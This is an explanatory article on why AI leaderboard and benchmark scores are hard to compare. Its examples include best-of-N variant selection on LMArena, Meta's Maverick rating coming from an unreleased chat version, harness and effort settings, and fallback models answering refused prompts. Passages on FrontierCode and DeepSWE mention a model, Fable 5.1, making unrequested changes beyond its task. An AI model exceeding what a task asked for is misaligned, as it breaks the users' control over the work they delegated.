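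Arena also showed some models much more often than others. In the researchers' sample, the highest daily share of battles was 34% for a model from OpenAI or Google and 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company. Each figure comes from only 100 to 152 battles on a single day, and OpenAI's peak came just after it released GPT-4.5. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to give users a better experience. That aim is reasonable, but the practice also gives the leading companies the most data to help them stay ahead.

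To see whether Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, did not improve with more Arena data and were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

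The paper's widely quoted 112% gain is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result doesn't apply to Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. According to the paper, ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those of human voters. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate a model whose training prepared it for that kind of prompt.

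The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a small model with Arena's prompts, but it isn't enough to predict how many rating points a large company would gain. The researchers call their estimate conservative because such companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But a company with a popular chatbot already has many similar conversations, so Arena data may add less.

In the single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's.

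Retirement also affects access to data, since a model that no longer appears in battles collects no more prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 models as silently retired, and these averaged 10 battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The paper's breakdown by licence suggests the 205 include models on Arena's official list of retired models, which would leave about 167 that disappeared without notice. The paper found that 80% of proprietary models had been retired, officially or silently, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. The difference is modest, but the lack of notice was a fair complaint. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its current policy is to record them in a public list.

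### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 had a different problem, because the score it advertised for Maverick came from a version that people could not download. The announcement, which Willison quotes, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that version had reached second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

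After complaints, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

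Meta said it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. However, the result carried no notice that it didn't apply to the downloadable model. LMArena said Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

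A drop of 30 places is too large to blame on luck, particularly when the two versions wrote so differently. The central fault was that Meta advertised the model it released with the rating of a chat version it had not released, rather than that it tested many variants. If Meta had released the chat version, the rating would have described a model that people could use, even if the style of its answers had won many of the votes. Later that month, in a post that Willison quotes, Arena defended its policy by saying, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." But it had just published a score for a version of Maverick that Meta had not released.

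### Arena's rules in 2026

One of Arena's two current procedures for unreleased models is anonymous testing, in which only the developer sees the result. If the developer later releases the model, its rating is preliminary at first.

The other procedure, early access, lets a model appear on the leaderboard at launch, before it is available anywhere else. The model must be open to Arena's users in ordinary one-model chats. Arena also sets these conditions:

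- The developer publicly commits to making the model available worldwide within two weeks of the rating's publication.
- The developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- Arena keeps access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the developer breaks any of these conditions, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rating stays preliminary until the official release.

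Under these rules Meta would have had to release the chat version of Maverick, make a false statement or give up the launch rating. The two-week limit shortens the time a company can advertise a rating for a model that outsiders can't test elsewhere. The 30-day rule makes it harder to replace the tested model with a cheaper one after launch, but only for a month.

The written confirmation depends mostly on the developer's honesty. Arena could check it by keeping the tested version for a while and running it against the released one. If the two are identical, each should win about 47% to 53% of 1,000 votes without ties. Arena's policy also lists the confirmation only as a condition of early access. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it in the usual way, the only safeguard the policy lists is the preliminary label.

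That label now covers more models than Arena first planned. In 2025 LMArena proposed a "provisional" label only for developers that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and would have removed it after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule applies to any model with votes from before its release, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove the label and doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count afterwards. If 3,000 earlier votes are combined with 2,000 fresh ones, the best of 50 identical variants would still be rated about 9 points too high. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings in July 2026.

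The policy's wording has also changed during 2026. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, allowed the developer of a public model to choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A company could use this prompt to change a model's style without changing the model itself. The newer policy neither mentions nor forbids this option.

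Developers may still test as many variants as Arena has room for, although the critics had suggested a limit of about three at a time. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model, since Arena reserves only 20% for pairs of public models. Developers can withdraw an anonymous variant at any point, but nobody can stop a public model's test once it has begun. The results of the losing variants stay private, and Arena doesn't promise to publish even the number of them.

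Arena has therefore done more about mismatched models than about best-of-N selection. Its team defended testing before release in a statement that The Decoder quotes, writing that if such testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Developers have an understandable reason to keep results private, since the scores of unreleased models could reveal their plans. But Arena could publish the number of variants and the spread of their ratings without describing any of them.

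Without those figures, readers can only estimate how much luck might have added to a rating. The best of 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each would be rated about 22 points too high, so a preliminary lead smaller than that may disappear as fresh votes come in. A larger lead is more likely to last, but it may still reflect a style the developer chose for Arena's voters.

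## Running the models under the same conditions

A developer can test exactly the model it sells and still get a score that isn't comparable with its rivals'. The score also depends on the harness, the effort setting, the number of attempts, the limits on time and money, and the version of the benchmark. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models with tables of scores. Many rows in those tables combine numbers from different tests, even though they look like the results of head-to-head tests.

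### One benchmark in four launches

All four companies reported scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 programming tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch. The table shows the main figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page. Google's figures are taken from the software company Vellum, which reproduces them.

| Model | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
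| Muse Spark 1.3 | | | 75.4% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | | 73.7% | | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | | | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | | | 67.4% |

Marie (2026) traced many of these numbers in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Google and Meta took their rivals' scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard, and OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's exactly. According to Epoch AI, every model on the leaderboard runs the full set four times in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, without internet access. Timeouts count as failures, but errors on the provider's side don't count.

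The scores for Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are therefore comparable. Muse Spark's 75.4% is nearly as comparable. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) reports that Meta used the same harness at maximum effort. But Meta ran the test itself and gave no error range, and the leaderboard still didn't list the model on 4 September. Muse Spark leads Opus 5 by about two tasks. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* adds that customers couldn't yet use the maximum-effort setting.

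The scores for Astra and Fable 5.1 are the hardest to compare. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the harness it used for DeepSWE, though Anthropic averaged five trials at maximum effort. Without knowing the harness, we can't conclude from the table that Fable 5.1 is worse at this work than Fable 5. Anthropic attributes part of the low score to hidden tests that were written for a single reference solution and failed Fable 5.1 for doing more than a task required. Epoch AI, however, describes the tests as checking behaviour rather than a specific implementation. Settling this would require reviewing other models' failures too, since they may have lost points in the same way. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 ranks first on a different measure, Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, with 70 points to Astra's 67.

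### Harness, prompts and tools

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with those from OpenAI's Codex harness and with the scores developers had reported.

| Model | Developer's figure | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
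| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points when both run in the Terminus-2 harness, but trails it by 4.3 in the developers' own figures. GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and the nano version scored almost 15 points higher, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one harness to the other. Naming the harness isn't enough to make scores comparable either, because CAIS's result for GPT-5.4 in Codex was still 3 points below OpenAI's.

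Prompts can differ even within the same harness. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from the company Cognition, fails any solution that changes files outside the task. OpenAI ran Astra with an added instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. OpenAI says the instruction resembles the one in Codex and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced such changes by Fable 5.1, but reported the score without that instruction. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 64.5% to 63.6% on the extended set. Neither company published its model's scores both with and without the added instruction, and the 0.9-point lead is small enough that the instruction could account for it.

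The effect of tools is easier to measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised Fable 5.1's score from 60.9% to 65.0% and Opus 5's from 56.6% to 63.6%. A table comparing Opus 5 with tools to Fable 5.1 without them would put Opus 5 ahead, even though Fable 5.1 scores higher when both models have tools or neither does.

### Effort, attempts and limits

ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with ARC-AGI-3's standard harness. With the harness that preserves its hidden reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none", so the effect of the effort setting can depend on the harness.

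More effort can also lower a score. Fable 5.1 does best on FrontierCode at medium effort, because at higher settings it makes more small changes that nobody asked for. Fable 5's score keeps rising with effort. Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead at low and medium effort and behind at every higher setting, so which model scores higher depends on the setting the tester chooses.

OpenAI's rule of reporting the highest score from any effort setting avoids that problem but brings back best-of-N selection. If six settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average. As with variants, a rerun would remove the excess.

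The number of attempts also affects scores. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If each of Sol's attempts at every task had had an independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved 96% within four. The much smaller gain shows that Sol mostly failed the same tasks each time.

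A limit that one model reaches and another doesn't can exaggerate the gap between them. On OpenAI's set of recent software flaws, Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is seven times the first figure but only 3.4 times the second. TNW reports that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol, so the higher figure doesn't fairly describe the product either.

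### Different tasks under one name

Testers often leave out tasks that don't run on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Leaving out the 16 tasks Epoch excludes would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Even if a model solved every other task and none of those 16, leaving them out would raise its score by only 3.2 points.

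A new benchmark version can affect results far more, though it doesn't always. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that pass rates and the models' order changed little after Datacurve changed how the benchmark ran and graded models between v1 and v1.1. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, two models swapped places between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 5 by 88.8% to 86.7% in Meta's table for version 2.1, but Opus 5 leads by 51.8% to 37.3% on the public leaderboard for version 4.0. The harnesses also differed, so the new tasks may not account for the whole reversal.

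Sometimes two companies appear to use the same version of a benchmark, but their results show that something else differed. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra. But the companies also report very different scores for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gets 46.7% in Meta's table and 18.1% in OpenAI's. Muse Spark therefore leads Sol by about 3 points, while Astra leads it by about 23. Astra is probably better on this benchmark despite its lower score, but the size of its lead over Muse Spark is unknown because a gap measured under one set of conditions doesn't carry over exactly to another.

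The grading rule may also differ. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit for unfinished tasks and 41.7% without it. Even when all the reported scores included partial credit, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's results, 70.2% in OpenAI's table and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI chose not to use Anthropic's modified settings and ran only a subset of the benchmark that works without internet access.

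### Copied scores and fresh ones

Copying a rival's published score is normal practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* evaluation says that scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless otherwise stated, and that Google ran some tests itself where no published score existed. Marie argues that a copied score can be better than a rerun in a harness the tester doesn't know how to set up. The comparison is unfair when a new model is tested with the latest harness and carefully chosen settings while its rivals keep their old scores.

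Rerunning a benchmark can give a different score from the one a model's developer reported. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% in that test, but Anthropic reports 62.1%. Astra scored 63.4%, so its lead is 5.3 points using OpenAI's rerun and 1.3 points using Anthropic's figure. OpenAI graded all the models the same way, which is a good reason to prefer its rerun, but publishing both figures would let readers see how much Astra's lead depends on that choice.

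An old score may no longer describe the service that customers use. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, then restored it with a new cybersecurity filter. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, from the company Mercor, reports that the restored model scored 54.8% on Mercor's programming benchmark, APEX-SWE, about 10 points less than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software, where its score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On Mercor's benchmark of office work, its score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

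### One harness for all, or each model's own

The case for a uniform harness, such as ARC Prize's standard one, is that no company can score higher by engineering a better harness. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

OpenAI objects that the standard harness handicaps its models. The harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest messages once the record passes 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and sells them with both features. With both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

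OpenAI is right that a uniform harness isn't automatically neutral. CAIS's results support this, since the GPT models lost several points with the plain command line, while Opus 4.5 scored almost the same as in Anthropic's report and Opus 4.6 scored higher. But letting every developer choose its own harness favors the company that spends most on tuning, and there may be nobody left to tune a harness for an older model.

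A strong harness can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that its harness raised Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Part of that gain could come from easier games if the team used the public set, on which Sol scored higher than on the semi-private set. Still, Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 30 points in the standard harness, while both score at or near the maximum with the stronger harnesses.

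A company choosing an agent should test each model in the product it would buy. A researcher asking whether a new model is more capable than an old one should run both in the same harness. When the budget allows, the evaluator should run each model both ways to see whether the choice of harness changes the ranking. If it does, as it did for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, the evaluator should report both results and not pick one.

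### Services that call a second model

After Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it could be unclear which model a test was rating. Anthropic's filters screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal instead, and could retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

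*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators treated fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis counted them, on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and ranked Fable 5 first. Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback and another that counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the model's GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank there from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied the right answer to more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions.

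Fallback can also lower the headline model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World (2026) lists 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

How refusals are scored matters especially when a service that sends refused questions to a fallback model is compared with a single open-weight model. Suppose the service's main model refuses 8 of 100 questions and answers 85% of the other 92 correctly, and the fallback model answers 6 of the 8 correctly. The service scores 84% with the fallback and 78% if refusals count as failures, so an open-weight model that scores 80% beats it only if refusals count as failures.

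Counting the fallback model's answers is fair to customers, because they receive those answers. But the combined score is a poor measure of the main model, and the open model might also score higher if a partner took over its hardest questions. Refused questions may be harder than average, so an evaluator who leaves them out for the main model should also leave them out for the open model. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports both comparisons. On the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the fallback model's answers included, the combined service passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. An evaluator should report the combined score under the names of both the main and fallback models, add a score that counts refusals as failures, and compare the main model with its rival on the questions the main model answered itself.

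### Plotting score against cost

Any single spending limit favours some models over others. To avoid choosing a limit, an evaluator can run every model at several effort levels, plot each score against the average cost per task, and join each model's points with a line. The model with the highest line at a given budget is the best choice for that budget. If two lines cross, the ranking depends on how much the customer wants to spend. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins results at different reasoning levels in this way.

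Such a plot can show that one model does at least as well as another for less money. On CursorBench, from the company behind the Cursor code editor, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort for $3.53 a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at maximum effort for $5.69. Judging by this benchmark alone, a customer has no reason to pay for Sol at that setting. Fable 5.1 reached 73.4% at maximum effort.

Running a model at higher effort can cost less. In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, Astra's full run cost $49,791 with effort set to "none" and $26,098 at maximum, where it also scored much higher.

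Dividing successes by cost can mislead. Together AI, which hosts open models, compared two models on DeepSWE. Claude Fable 5 passed 69.7% at $21.63 an attempt, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 62.8% at $0.24. At those rates, $100 yields about 3 solved tasks with Fable and 260 with DeepSeek. But solving 260 easier tasks doesn't help a customer who needs one particular task solved. Repeated cheap attempts help only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. Prices also change, so evaluators should publish the number of tokens each model used along with the cost.

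### How large a gap has to be

If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs at about that level has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points, so a lead has to be about 5 points before its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

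When both models take the same tasks, the evaluator can again compare them task by task, which reduces the error. If their scores are close and they disagree on a share d of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is about

√(d / n)

If the two models disagree on 10% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points, so a lead of 2.8 points is enough to reach two standard errors. The new model would have that lead if it alone passed 32 tasks and the old model alone passed 18.

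This calculation requires the result of every task, which a score copied from a launch table doesn't include. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page has more than 36,000 individual results from 68 test subjects, so anyone can compare those subjects this way. If two models get different results on 10% of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3 points. Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over Astra is far too small to establish a difference, even if the two companies had used identical conditions.

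Repeating the test removes only some of the luck. Suppose a model always passes 70% of 500 tasks, always fails 10% and passes the remaining 20% half the time. Its score from one run has a standard error of 1.8 points. Averaging five runs reduces this only to 1.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 500 tasks the benchmark contains. If a second model has the same pattern on the same tasks, the two models disagree on 10% of them in any one run, on average, purely by chance. Running each model five times then cuts the standard error of the gap between their scores from 1.4 points to 0.6. Repeated runs help less when the models consistently solve different tasks.

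Anthropic's figures show why error ranges need an explanation. It gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, with at least 10 trials per task on both. Anthropic says the science errors are larger because models solve most of those tasks either nearly always or hardly ever, so repeated trials add little information. But counting each of the 660 or 990 Terminal-Bench 4.0 trials as a separate task would also give standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points, so those errors may understate how much the scores would change with a new set of tasks.

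To call two models tied, the evaluator should decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, say 2 points, and check that the gap's whole confidence interval falls within that margin. A measured gap of 0.5 points with an interval from −0.7 to 1.7 is then a tie. A gap of 2 points with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8 is undecided and needs more tasks or runs, even though the interval includes zero. Overlapping intervals around the two separate scores don't establish a tie. Scores of 78% and 82% on the same 500 tasks have overlapping intervals, but if only one model succeeds on 10% of the tasks and both get the same result on the rest, a paired comparison shows a clear 4-point gap.

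### Rerunning an older model beside a new one

1. Check that the older model is still available in the version that earned the published score. If the developer has changed the model or its filters, label the result as a test of the current service.

2. Fix the benchmark version, the task list and the grading rule. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* package helps with this by specifying the version of each project, the software environment and the resource limits.

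3. Try to reproduce one of the older model's published scores in its original harness. CAIS did this with GPT-5.4. A large mismatch means that something in the setup is wrong or that the original report left something out.

4. Choose a common harness, and add each developer's own if the budget allows. Turn on every feature that the older model supports, and close off any access to the answers.

5. Run a few tasks that won't count towards the result. If the older model keeps hitting the limits on turns, tokens or time, raise them for both models. Then fix the effort levels and the number of attempts.

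6. Test both models in the same period, on the same machines, alternating between them. The code-review company CodeRabbit tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with different versions of its review system, and rightly warned that the comparison shows only the direction of the change.

7. Apply one rule to errors, refusals and timeouts, and search the logs for answers that came from a fallback model.

8. Compare the results task by task. Report the gap with its confidence interval, the cost of each model and the older model's original score. If the rerun differs from the original by more than chance would explain, look for the cause before announcing that the new model has won.

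## What to publish with a score

An evaluator who reruns an older model needs details that the original report often left out. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's harness, it got a score 3 points below OpenAI's, and no one can tell why from the two scores alone. A developer can prevent most of this confusion by publishing ten items with each score, most of them only a line long.

### Ten items and the false impressions they prevent

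| Publish | Without it, readers may wrongly believe that |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version and test date | the score describes the model on sale today |
| 2. Training cutoff | the questions were new to the model |
| 3. Benchmark version, answer format and grading rule | two scores under one name come from the same test |
| 4. Harness, prompts, effort setting and limits | the whole gap comes from the models |
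| 5. Number of variants tested, and number of runs of each | the score is typical, when it is the best of many |
| 6. Uncertainty, and what it covers | a small lead is a real difference |
| 7. Leak checks, with the method and the findings | somebody looked for leaks and found none |
| 8. Excluded tasks, refusals and errors | the score covers the whole benchmark |
| 9. Source of each rival's score | one tester ran all the models in the same way |
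| 10. Per-task results and transcripts | every pass is a real solution and every failure is the model's fault |

The evaluator can copy the first four items from the test plan, record the next four during and after the run, and add the last two when making the results table.

A benchmark's answer format can hide progress from one model to the next. OpenAI's report on o3 gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, use this case to argue that developers should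 explain how a change of format may affect the result. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published the one it recommended, but readers were not warned that the easier version might have reached its ceiling.

A score should come with separate counts of variants and runs, because "five trials" could mean the average of five runs or the best of five variants. Any error range should specify whether it covers chance variation between runs, the choice of questions, or both. NIST, the US government's standards institute, analysed 22 models on three benchmarks in its publication AI 800-3 and found that a more explicit statistical model often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

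Transcripts record what a model wrote and did during the test, so they can show how it failed. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers at Princeton University, gives an example from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Two agents with the same score could differ greatly in how often they overcharge customers, which matters to a company choosing between them.

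### An audit trail for the benchmark

Complete details of a run don't help much if the benchmark itself is faulty. In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which five things would accompany every score:

- how people reviewed the benchmark by hand, and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require, such as the name of a function
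- what the benchmark's builders or testers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

Ganhotra's main example is that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and then for SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra complains that in both cases OpenAI published its findings but not the per-task labels showing which tasks its reviewers had judged faulty.

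Without the labels, we know only that if 200 tasks are broken, the best model on SWE-Bench Pro solved between 73% and 100% of the sound ones. With the labels and each model's per-task results, anyone could replace that range with a single number and check whether two closely ranked models change places. The benchmark's builders could also dispute individual verdicts, which matters because OpenAI's two reviews differed by at least 49 tasks.

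Fear of leaks is a weak reason to keep these labels private, because the tasks are already public and OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark. Cost is a better objection to the wider proposal. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, and few leaderboards could afford those 1,430 reviews. A smaller leaderboard could audit 50 tasks chosen at random and publish the verdict on each. If 15 were broken, the true share of broken tasks in the benchmark would probably be between 17% and 43%. That range is too wide to correct scores, but readers would know not to rely on a lead of a few points.

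### Internal benchmarks in launch posts

Launch posts now include scores on several private benchmarks, which outsiders can't audit. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, the announcement gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the benchmark's contents or how OpenAI had checked it. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal test of coding agents. Cursor led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench.

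Readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5's 4.6-point gain is larger than chance alone would produce. If the two models got different results on 20% of the tasks, the gap would have a standard error of 4.5 points on a 100-task benchmark and 1.4 points on a 1,000-task one. OpenAI could settle this without revealing any questions by publishing the number of tasks and how many each model passed that the other failed.

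Rival developers are less likely to have trained on the questions in a company's internal benchmark, and the company can take tasks from the work its customers actually do. An internal benchmark may be better than an old public test for comparing two of the company's own models. But the company can also use the benchmark to guide training, and it can choose which of its internal benchmarks to mention. To support a claim that it leads the market, a company needs a test that its rivals can also take. If it wants to keep its questions private, it could let an outside evaluator run competing models on them and publish all the scores.

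### How much developers disclose

The largest measurement comes from Reuel and colleagues, who collected about 102,000 published results. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and checked each for a few basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The limit on answer length was missing in 95.6%, and the temperature in 93.9%. No entry for an agent benchmark recorded the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

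For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outside testers, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' entries contained an average of 16.6%. Developers may have published some of the missing settings, because the database relies on automatic converters and copied leaderboards that may have missed details in long reports. If outside testers more often use software that exports its settings, that could also explain part of the gap.

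Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Reuel and colleagues also found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had measured the same thing, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, and two honest runs on a small benchmark can differ by that much. But the settings are missing, so nobody can tell which differences are due to chance and which to the harness.

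Reed and colleagues used a checklist called STREAM to assess the chemical and biological risk sections of three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria and at least partly met another 8, but none met the remaining 7. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

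Quality also varied within reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Google's best result was 5 of 19, and Anthropic's was 11 of 23. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which may have made them strict judges, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so the average report was probably worse.

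Commercial secrecy can't be the only cause, because academics leave out the same details. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that only 36 of 3,052 academic papers evaluating AI models, or 1.2%, disclosed every applicable detail of the model's configuration. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. Many of these omissions are probably due to habit, and a reporting template could correct them more easily than a law could.

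Reports of outside audits have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers' system cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods, and it cites analyses suggesting that reporting quality has declined.

### Standards and whom they bind

The most general guidance for benchmark reports is still a draft, NIST's AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, took comments until 31 March. In early December 2026, the list of updates from NIST's AI centre showed no final version. The Princeton letter quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". In the draft, NIST also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging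 practice and asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

A network of nine countries and the European Union built on the draft in July. The network's *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises outside evaluators to grade all models by the same criteria, but lets them adapt the prompts to each model if they want to measure its best performance. They should then record every change, the reason for it and its effect. This is a sensible compromise, because readers can see how much help each model received.

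*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more specific checklist for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society before writing it. The checklist covers the exact model version, the number of questions, the grading method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Readers can use it to assess how clearly a developer reports a test, but not whether the test was good. It is meant to support judgements about danger, so it does not cover how many variants the developer tried before choosing one.

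The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document how they tested them and to give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. The July 2025 Code of Practice offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Companies that sign the chapter send their full model reports to the AI Office, but publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

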